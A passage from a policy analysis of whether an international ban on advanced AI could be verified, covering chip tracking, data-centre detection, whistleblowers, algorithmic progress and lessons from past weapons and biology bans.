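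Timing is probably the hardest problem for MAIM. A government that attacked too early would risk a war over a project that might have been harmless, and one that waited too long might face a finished superintelligence. MAIM requires governments to judge how close a rival is to success, which nuclear deterrence doesn't, because the missiles already exist. If AI can automate its own development, a worrying project might become a decisive one in only a few months.

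## Whether a secret project could be detected under a ban

A government has little reason to honor a ban if it doubts it could catch a violator in time. A covert project would need chips, electricity and cooling, skilled people, and enough time to overtake the models that existed when the ban began. Chip sales leave records, and satellites can photograph a large data center. Specialists are harder to track, though there are fairly few of them, and research on a handful of chips leaves almost no trace.

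*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' work into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that known chips aren't doing anything forbidden. It examines eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and considers what would happen to each method as dangerous AI came to need fewer chips. It concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail first, because the other two jobs deal with chips that inspectors already know about.

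### Tracking new chips

Advanced AI chip production depends on very few companies, including TSMC, ASML, and the only three makers of the fast memory these chips use, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and follow each one to a declared data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, and that governments could halt production if it didn't. They don't expect anyone to build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years, because it would be too large and complex.

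The record of export controls is less encouraging. The United States has tried to keep its best chips out of China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

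Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told a House committee that journalists had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks. Each network provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*).

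A treaty should track chips better than export controls do. Export controls try to keep chips out of a country whose government wants them, while under a treaty both governments would have inspectors along the whole supply chain, and every chip would have an assigned place. But a system that tracked only new production would miss the chips already smuggled into China.

### Finding existing chips

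Governments would have to declare the chips they already had, and inspectors would compare the declarations with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had traced only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking for the largest sites and using public sources. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of a podcast on verification, say about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare. Both figures can be right, since the 15 percent is what outsiders have found and the 99 percent is what honest governments could reveal.

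A dishonest declaration of chips might be hard to disprove. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates that both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the researchers were confident only that this was within an order of magnitude of the true total. If China left 100,000 chips out of its declaration, the declared total would still agree with both estimates.

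Inspectors would also have to look for data centers. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. It could fit into 2,000 square meters, but it would need cooling equipment that is very unusual on a building of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an automated classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Small data centers are also hard to identify from electricity records, because they use no more power than many ordinary businesses. Large ones can be confused with factories and cryptocurrency mines, which also use a lot of power day and night.

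Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites with 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though sites near the upper end would be difficult to hide. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rely mainly on tracking chips and use searches for secret data centers as a supplement. They expect developers to get better at training one model across many sites, so a violator might not need a conspicuous building. Training this way is still difficult, and the largest successful run has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance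 State*.

### Inspecting known data centers

If governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the other methods they studied need years of research and development. For example, governments could check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to servers in known places, but current chips probably aren't secure enough against tampering for governments to trust the results.

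A data center could use the same chips to legally answer customers' questions with an existing model or to illegally train a new one, so counting chips doesn't reveal which it is doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to tell the difference by metering a site's power use at least twice a second and looking for the pattern that appears when many chips train a model in step.

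The test classifies five minutes of readings at a time, and the researchers set it to raise a false alarm in 1 percent of these periods. A data center that follows the rules would produce about three false alarms a day. If a disguised training run set off the alarm in only 5 percent of periods, a hypothetical figure, it would produce about 14 alarms a day, and inspectors would soon notice the difference. Most attempts at disguise failed in the experiments, and the few that worked made training slower or less effective. The method works only at sites that inspectors know about.

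Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the work a data center had declared and compare the results. The inspectors would need computers that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart think would be hard to achieve. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could run trained models but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. This would require only minor changes to existing technology. They also think engineers could design and test a secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that verification hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

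If doubts remained after all this, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a reliable last resort. It would waste expensive equipment, but it would let a treaty take effect without waiting for better technology.

### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

Governments can watch each other for signs of a secret project without permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists satellite and infrared images, energy data and customs records among the ways to find undeclared data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adds supplier records for specialized parts. Inspectors could use this evidence to decide where to look, but under the draft treaty the United States or China could still veto an inspection of its own territory.

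Informants may be more likely than satellites to reveal a secret project. The National Academies concluded that human intelligence is the surest way to find a hidden store of nuclear weapons. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods for enforcing limits on research, and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding secret projects. Scher suggests paying them as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

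Investigators would have a manageable number of people to watch, since Scher estimates that tens of thousands could contribute to frontier AI. Besides the interviews and job tracking in the draft treaty, governments could run sting operations to catch people willing to join an illegal project. Scher would also fund research into lie detection. Polygraphs are unreliable for screening people, but a suspicious result could prompt a closer look.

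AI companies would remain open to serve existing models, so they would need a different kind of supervision. Scher proposes permanent auditors, statements signed by several employees from different departments, and AI systems that check the company's code for forbidden research. An AI reviewer could report a violation without revealing trade secrets to foreign inspectors. Somebody would still have to check that it received all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

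Governments already know how to conduct interviews and run whistleblower programs, so these methods suit a treaty that has to start soon. They would work best against a project with a large staff. They would be less effective if a government chose its staff for loyalty, or if AI did most of the research and few people knew enough to report it. Scher notes that AI systems that do research are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. But constantly monitoring an AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring a person.

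### How long a project might stay hidden

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate what a secret project could achieve. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, describes a future in which the United States and China audit each other's data centers and advance together under an agreed limit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the forecasters think governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips by using customer records and spotting large data centers. They calculate that a project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They estimate a less than 10 percent chance that a secret project would both stay hidden and move fast enough to win.

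These figures assume that governments track chips well. Of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted, 1.5 percent is about 300,000, less than a third of the roughly one million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for in public data. The ten-year estimate can't come from the computing needed for one training run, because 300,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in about ten days if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The forecasters must think that a project would need much more research and computing to get from there to superintelligence. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much more because nobody has built superintelligence.

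Plan A's figures are also more favorable than they would be under a ban, because the legal projects keep improving. A covert project has to catch up with models that are still advancing, whereas under a complete halt it would only have to pass the models that existed when the halt began.

The longer a secret project runs, the more likely it is to be exposed, because every extra month is another chance for somebody to talk. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has a 2 percent chance of exposure each month. It would have a 62 percent chance of staying hidden for two years, but only a 9 percent chance for ten. So even weak detection would probably catch a slow project. This calculation assumes that the monthly risk stays constant, but a project that has escaped notice for three years may be very well hidden, and its risk in the fourth year may be lower than 2 percent a month.

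A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might sign the agreement and cheat even if its covert project was likely to fail, because the agreement would still slow the United States. This is a reason to expect cheating, but it doesn't show that the covert project would succeed.

Detection also has to come early enough for a response. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from copying and it would have less and less left to copy. If both countries paused but kept building computers, with computing power doubling every six months, the gap in capability would stay the same. But a follower that started to cheat at month 24 of the pause would close that gap in only 5.74 months.

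With less time to respond, each country has to spend more on monitoring to deter the other. In Gan's main example, this cost exceeds the benefit of cooperating once the available time falls below 6.89 months, in month 18.9 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last until month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. Sustaining an agreement is harder when the countries have equal computing power, because a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

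Gan presents these numbers as a scenario rather than a forecast, and they depend on assumptions about what each government values. But a long pause can't rely on the monitoring that was adequate at the start. In the model, that monitoring stops being adequate because the countries keep adding computers, so limiting chip production would help. That limit wouldn't be enough if better algorithms let a cheater do more with the same chips.

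### How much algorithmic progress would help a cheat

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which amounts to a hundredfold drop in about 4.2 years. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimate that it falls about sixfold each year, which would shorten this to about 2.6 years. To keep up with the faster rate, a treaty that started with a limit of 10²² FLOP would have to lower it so far in five years that a single H100 could exceed it in an hour.

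Frontier models also take less compute than many people assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that outsiders' estimates had usually been too high, and that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability gains in recent years.

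The table shows what hidden clusters could do at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip. The last two columns give the number of years before better algorithms would let a cluster match today's 10²⁶-operation model with one year of training. The smallest cluster is the largest that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. (Scher and colleagues' own figures assume that its chips run about two and a half times as fast.)

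| Hidden H100s | Operations in a year | Time to reach 10²⁶ today | Wait at threefold progress | Wait at sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 × 10²³ | 500 years | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 79 years | 4.0 years | 2.4 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 8 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 9.5 months | None | None |

The smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find has about 10,000 H100s, which is enough to train a model on the scale of most 2026 Claude models in less than a year. Searching for hidden buildings therefore gives little protection against a competent government that wants to repeat what companies have already done.

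Repeating it would not be enough to build superintelligence. A developer also needs computing power for experiments and failed attempts, and a covert project would have to go beyond the models that existed when the ban began. But the project could start from a copy of one of those models, some of which can already help with AI research, instead of training its own from scratch. The table is therefore a poor guide to when a cheat would succeed, but it is better evidence that small clusters will not stay harmless for long if algorithms keep improving at the present rate.

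Astral Codex Ten accepts that verification would eventually fail. Once hardware like a university's could train a dangerous AI, any country might be hiding a few suitable computers, and no agreement between governments that distrusted each other could survive. Plan A's forecasters hope to finish the work on alignment before then.

### Whether limits on research would slow the progress

The estimates of threefold and sixfold progress describe a period when thousands of well-paid people were working openly on AI. Under a ban, most of them would move to other jobs, and investors would stop funding the research. Scher guesses that the total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

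How much this would help depends on how progress responds to research effort. Progress might fall in proportion to effort, or there might be diminishing returns, so that losing most of the researchers would slow it less. Gan, for example, assumes that quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles its speed. The table applies both possibilities to research effort as a whole. Each range starts with the result for sixfold annual progress before the ban and ends with the result for threefold.

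| Effort left after the ban | Years for compute needs to fall a hundredfold, if progress is proportional to effort | If progress follows the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.6 to 4.2 | 2.6 to 4.2 |
| 10 percent | 26 to 42 | 8 to 13 |
| 1 percent | 260 to 420 | 26 to 42 |

If Scher's guess is right, a training run of 10²² operations would match what a run of 10²⁴ does now in less than five years, but limits on research could extend that to between eight years and several centuries. The draft treaty could hardly last without these limits, though they are one of its least popular parts.

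They would also be the hardest part to verify. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. The treaty would leave alone clusters twice that size, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such small clusters. But many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. A researcher who couldn't run large tests would often not know which ideas to trust, so limits on chips would slow research as well as training.

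The total amount of research effort may be a misleading measure of the danger. A tenth of the pre-ban effort would be much more dangerous in one secret government program than spread among hobbyists, because the program could concentrate on the most promising ideas and test them on hidden chips. The threat of prison would not deter people whose own government had ordered the work. If AI systems took over the research, the number of people who had left the field would also matter much less.

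### What a cheat would still face

Scher and colleagues admit that a covert state project could make their treaty fail. They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that advances in AI could make it less effective.

The admission would matter most if the honest countries had given up the means to respond, but under the draft treaty they would keep most of their chips in monitored data centers. If a covert project had 1.5 percent of the world's chips, everyone else would have more than 60 times as many, and could resume development with them after discovering it. Gan's model relies on this threat, because a government has less reason to cheat if it expects its rivals to restart in time to overtake it.

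But restarting would bring back the race that the ban was meant to prevent. A government that mainly feared Chinese or American domination might accept that, while one that agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares would instead have to find the covert project and stop it by sabotage or force.

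## What earlier bans and weapons races show

The Soviet biological weapons program is the largest known case of a government secretly breaking a weapons ban. It is a useful test of the hope that spies, inspectors or whistleblowers would expose a covert AGI project in time.

### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969 without waiting for other countries. Britain drafted a treaty that banned research and provided for inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

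At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own program. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, nominally a civilian biotechnology organization. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at 52 sites, and that about 15,000 more worked in military laboratories. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any Biopreparat site.

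Western governments had some warning of the Soviet biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and that President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years later. Western agencies had closed their biological weapons desks and cut their budgets after 1972, and they took the program seriously only after the head of one of its laboratories defected to Britain in October 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev then repeatedly denied that the program existed, and Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. In 2014 three of the military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

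This history supports the expectation that a ban on AGI would fail. About 65,000 people worked on the program, and for more than 15 years nobody exposed it convincingly, so a large staff doesn't guarantee an early whistleblower. Legal biotechnology provided cover, much as a data center that serves customers could hide a training run. But the treaty had no inspectors, and the West was hardly looking for violations. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would have inspectors from the start, though either superpower could keep them out of its own territory.

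It is less clear that the Soviet Union gained anything by cheating. Leitenberg found that its biological weapons could not have reached the continental United States outside Alaska, but Davis writes that missiles carrying plague were available before 1985. Either way, the United States could have responded to an attack with nuclear weapons. A country that had given up AGI might have no comparable way to respond to a rival that built it.

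Smaller countries also cheated. Iraq, which had signed the convention but not yet ratified it, made about 380,000 liters of botulinum toxin and had biological weapons ready for use by the end of 1990. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reported that the US State Department believes North Korea still has an offensive program. But the convention now has 189 member states (Biological Weapons Convention Implementation Support Unit, 2025), and AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that no country openly has a program.

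Secret violations can make a ban look more effective than it is. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists biological weapons among the technologies that people have chosen not to pursue, and dates that restraint from about the 1940s, but the Soviet Union was still running a biological weapons program half a century later.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons. President Kennedy said he was "haunted" by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine today, with about 12,187 warheads. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate* (Bleek) finds that 31 countries at least explored getting nuclear weapons, 17 started a program and ten obtained usable weapons. Those ten are today's nine and South Africa, which later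 dismantled its bombs.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. France and China, which already had the bomb, stayed out for more than twenty years, and so did several countries trying to build one. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. American protection also gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want their own weapons, and both superpowers pressed their allies not to build them.

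Kennedy's forecast may itself have helped prevent proliferation. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) calls the fear that nuclear power plants would lead to nuclear weapons partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because it led officials to adopt policies to prevent that. Sharpe worries that predictions of an AGI race will bring one about. The nuclear case shows that an alarming prediction can also have the opposite effect, if governments believe they can do something about the danger.

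The record of finding covert nuclear programs is mixed. The CIA failed to spot Israel's reactor at Dimona, and other agencies did worse, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*. Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections at its declared sites, but inspectors discovered how much it was hiding only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. They did better in North Korea the following year, when they noticed inconsistencies in its account of its plutonium. A dissident group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.

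The political scientist Alex Bollfrass compared Cold War intelligence estimates with what historians now know, and described the results in Good Authority. American and British estimates of other countries' nuclear programs were right well over 90 percent of the time. When the agencies were wrong, they usually made the dangerous mistake of underestimating a country's progress. Since the 1960s, they had done so ten times as often as they had exaggerated it.

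Bollfrass also found that stricter inspections produced better intelligence, even when inspectors only checked declared sites, because their presence made secret work harder to hide. That supports putting inspectors in known data centers under an AGI treaty. But intelligence agencies were less accurate about programs that relied heavily on imports, even though one would expect purchases to leave a trail. This suggests that relying mainly on tracking chip sales would be risky.

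Governments can also find a program and fail to stop it. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after inspectors had caught the discrepancy. Military strikes disabled Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 and 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Proliferation Case Studies*. Governments have therefore been willing to bomb a country to keep it from getting a dangerous technology, which Scher and colleagues would allow as a last resort. Nobody has done this to a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but enforcing an AGI ban against China or the United States might require it.

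Nuclear non-proliferation supports the claim that the United States and China could hold back most other countries, but it is much weaker evidence that they would restrain themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first bomb and let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. It limited who had an existing weapon, whereas a prohibition on AGI would have to stop the leading countries from making something new.

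In 1946 the American Baruch Plan proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to one work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). The same work argues that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small. If that is right, Amodei's plan to negotiate with China from a large lead may fail for the same reason the Baruch Plan did.

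The NPT is some evidence against Goertzel and Pitt's fear that a ban would move the most advanced work to rogue states. AI Impacts notes that cutting-edge nuclear research never moved to countries outside the treaty. India, Pakistan and North Korea seem to have reached roughly the level the superpowers were at in the 1940s and 1950s. However, the treaty let the leading weapons laboratories stay open, so their scientists had no need to go elsewhere.

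The treaty has also remained in force even though its last three review conferences ended without agreement, the latest in May 2026 after a deadlock over Iran. Goodman (2026) thinks such conferences should focus less on regional disputes (*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026).

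### The 1963 test ban

A ban can also leave out activities that nobody can check. By early 1963 the Soviet Union had accepted inspections in principle to verify a nuclear test ban, but the two sides couldn't agree on whether to hold three or seven a year. Inspections mattered because seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. That March, Kennedy ruled out any treaty that would let the Soviet Union conduct a series of underground tests undetected, according to a news digest by Realtime 1960s (1963).

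The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 avoided the problem of detecting underground tests by allowing them. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. Kennedy told reporters in mid-September that more than 90 governments had signed. The three original members stopped testing above ground, and radioactive fallout declined. France and China didn't join. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China did so until 1980.

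The three original members also set off more than a thousand underground explosions in the following decades and kept improving their weapons. AI Impacts suggests that test bans probably kept bombs from becoming ever more powerful, noting that the largest ever was exploded in 1961. But that was two years before the treaty, so the dates don't fit this explanation very well. More accurate missiles had also made enormous warheads less useful.

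Supporters of a ban on AGI can take encouragement from the nuclear test ban, because two hostile governments kept an agreement they could check. A similar agreement for AI would prohibit huge training runs but allow small experiments. But small experiments contribute a great deal to algorithmic progress, so such a ban could fail to prevent AGI, as the test ban failed to stop the arms race.

### Pauses in biology

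In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. They worried that a modified microbe might escape and spread disease. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with containment levels that were stricter for riskier experiments. Official American guidelines followed in July 1976.

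Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as a precedent for voluntary limits on research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Paul Berg, who led the original appeal, as writing 33 years later that none of the countless experiments since had been a hazard to public health. Nobody can tell how much the precautions contributed to this, because the microbes may never have been as dangerous as the biologists feared.

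The pause worked as a conditional moratorium should, ending once the scientists had agreed on safety rules. But it lasted only about seven months and covered a small community, much of which depended on the same public funders. Genentech, the first big company in the field, started in 1976, after the pause had ended. By contrast, none of the leading AI companies stopped after the open letter of March 2023.

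Restraint has lasted longer in human cloning. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Dozens of countries prohibit cloning a human baby, and nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists. But few people want to clone themselves and armies have no use for cloning, so the ban is fairly easy to keep.

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the related ban on germline editing, which means changing genes in a way that children can inherit. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. The work broke Chinese rules, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

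*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) cites the case to illustrate the trouble with unenforceable restrictions on freely available technology. A small team with ordinary equipment did succeed before anyone stopped it, but the births didn't set off a race. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, China tightened its laws, and no other team is publicly known to have produced an edited child. Society could absorb this violation because it affected three children. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, the first violation of a ban on it would kill everyone.

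Companies have since begun to test the ban. In 2025 Preventive, an American startup backed by Sam Altman among others, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Another startup, Manhattan Genomics, has similar aims. Both say they want to prevent inherited disease. Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering trials of edited embryos since late 2015, but investors evidently think such limits may not last. The taboo held when only academics were interested, but it may weaken once companies see a market.

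### The race against a German bomb

The Manhattan Project began as an attempt to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards such a weapon. The project cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its height.

Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb program. In November 1944 Alsos, an American mission sent to investigate German science, found documents in Strasbourg showing that the German effort was small and nowhere near success. The Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined it for fear of a German bomb, was the only scientist to leave because Germany was not close to having one. He left at the end of the year. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested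 its first bomb in July and in August dropped two on Japan, which had never been close to building one.

People who favor racing can fairly say that the Americans didn't know any of this in 1942, and that guessing wrong in the other direction might have been disastrous. Starting the project was reasonable. It is more troubling that almost nobody stopped working on it in late 1944, when the main reason for it disappeared. By then the project had a large staff and budget, and officials had found other uses for the bomb, including ending the war with Japan and impressing the Soviet Union. An AGI version of the Manhattan Project, like the one a congressional commission recommended in 2024, might also continue despite evidence that China was not racing.

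Americans misjudged a rival again in the late 1950s, when many politicians, including Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. By 1961 the Soviet Union had about four operational missiles that could reach the United States, and the Americans had many more.

### The hydrogen bomb

Helped by spying, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord draws on this spying to argue that even an AI project as well guarded as Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory, would leak ideas fast enough to keep rivals close behind. Its leaders therefore couldn't plan to put off safety work until just before they succeeded.

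The Soviet test led some American scientists and officials to demand a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, and in October 1949 all eight members present recommended against the program. Six said the United States should never build such a weapon. They argued that an American program would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that American atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if it did.

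The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because other countries could probably detect a test from far away. An AGI treaty could not rely on such detection, because a company could finish an AGI without any outward sign.

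On January 31, 1950, President Harry Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. He had reportedly asked his advisers whether the Soviets could build one, and they had said yes. The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that used some of the same physics in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

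Both sides of the AGI debate can use this story. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since at least 1948, so Truman's decision didn't start the Soviet program. One of those physicists, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or weakness. That supports the argument that a rival will carry on regardless. But Truman never offered the pledge, and Stalin died in March 1953, before either country had a hydrogen bomb it could easily use. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up quickly enough to be safe.

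The race for the atomic bomb also provides some evidence against the claim that whoever is first wins everything. For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it didn't come to dominate the Soviet Union. In 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first, and its leaders were unwilling to start another war. A superintelligence might give its owner power that is easier to use, and it could help extend its owner's lead, which a bomb can't do.

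### What separates the bans that held

The table compares the cases on five points that might explain how well each ban worked. The entries are rough judgments.

| Case | Military value | Can others see a violation? | Cost | Who could do it | Belief in the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Rarely | Low for a state | Many states | Wide | Large secret violations |
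| Spread of nuclear weapons | Very high | Sometimes | High | Dozens of states | Wide | Mostly held |
| Nuclear tests above ground | Moderate | Yes | High | A few states | Wide | Held among members |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Unclear | Rarely | Low | Specialist laboratories | Strong among researchers | Held for seven months |
| Cloning and editing babies | Very low | Often only after birth | Low | Many laboratories | Wide | One known violator |
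| AGI | Probably very high | Sometimes | Very high, but falling | A few companies | Divided | No ban yet |

A weapon's military value affects how much governments want to cheat on a ban, but it doesn't determine whether the ban will hold. Nuclear weapons are the most valuable in the table, yet most countries have gone without them. The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads and needed biological weapons less than almost any other country.

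How easily violations could be detected better explains which bans held. The superpowers banned only the nuclear tests they could monitor, while the worst violations were of the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspections. But the recombinant DNA pause didn't depend on detection, because the scientists who could do the experiments were the ones who feared them.

When a technology is expensive and few countries can build it, it is easier to know whom to watch. A nuclear program needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce, much as frontier AI needs advanced chips. But these barriers can weaken. From the 1980s, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, which made enrichment easier for countries that could not have developed it alone. Algorithmic progress could also weaken the barriers to AGI, and probably faster.

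A shared belief in the danger may matter most, and it can change quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban ten months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. Hatz's review describes a similar period after 1944, when leaders seriously discussed proposals that would normally have looked naive. A frightening AI accident could create another chance for agreement, but that chance may pass without one, as it did with the Baruch Plan.

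On these five points AGI most resembles the atomic bomb in the 1940s, which was very expensive, within reach of a few countries and expected to bring great power. No ban succeeded then. The resemblance would be weaker if leaders came to believe that AGI was likely to destroy its owner, because governments in the 1940s expected to control where a bomb exploded. In this respect AGI would be closer to biological weapons, which armies were willing to give up partly because a disease can spread back to the country that released it.

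### How far the comparison can go

The table has only five past cases, but five factors that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways. It is therefore easy to find a pattern that fits all five cases but does little to predict the next one.

The cases are also a biased sample, because people remember failed bans and new weapons more easily than technologies that nobody built. Edward Teller, who championed the hydrogen bomb, also proposed a bomb about 200 times as powerful as the largest ever tested, and few people have heard of it because the United States never built one. That bias makes restraint look rarer than it is. Undiscovered cheating makes restraint look more common. An observer in 1985, for example, would have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success. People arguing about AGI add their own bias when they pick cloning to show that bans work or the hydrogen bomb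 to show that they don't.

AGI's commercial value is its most important difference from past weapons programs. Nobody was making large profits from smallpox weapons or atmospheric tests when governments banned them. A nuclear program gives a country almost nothing until it has a bomb, so a government that quits halfway loses little except what it has spent. But companies already sell AI, and each improvement can earn money long before anyone reaches AGI.

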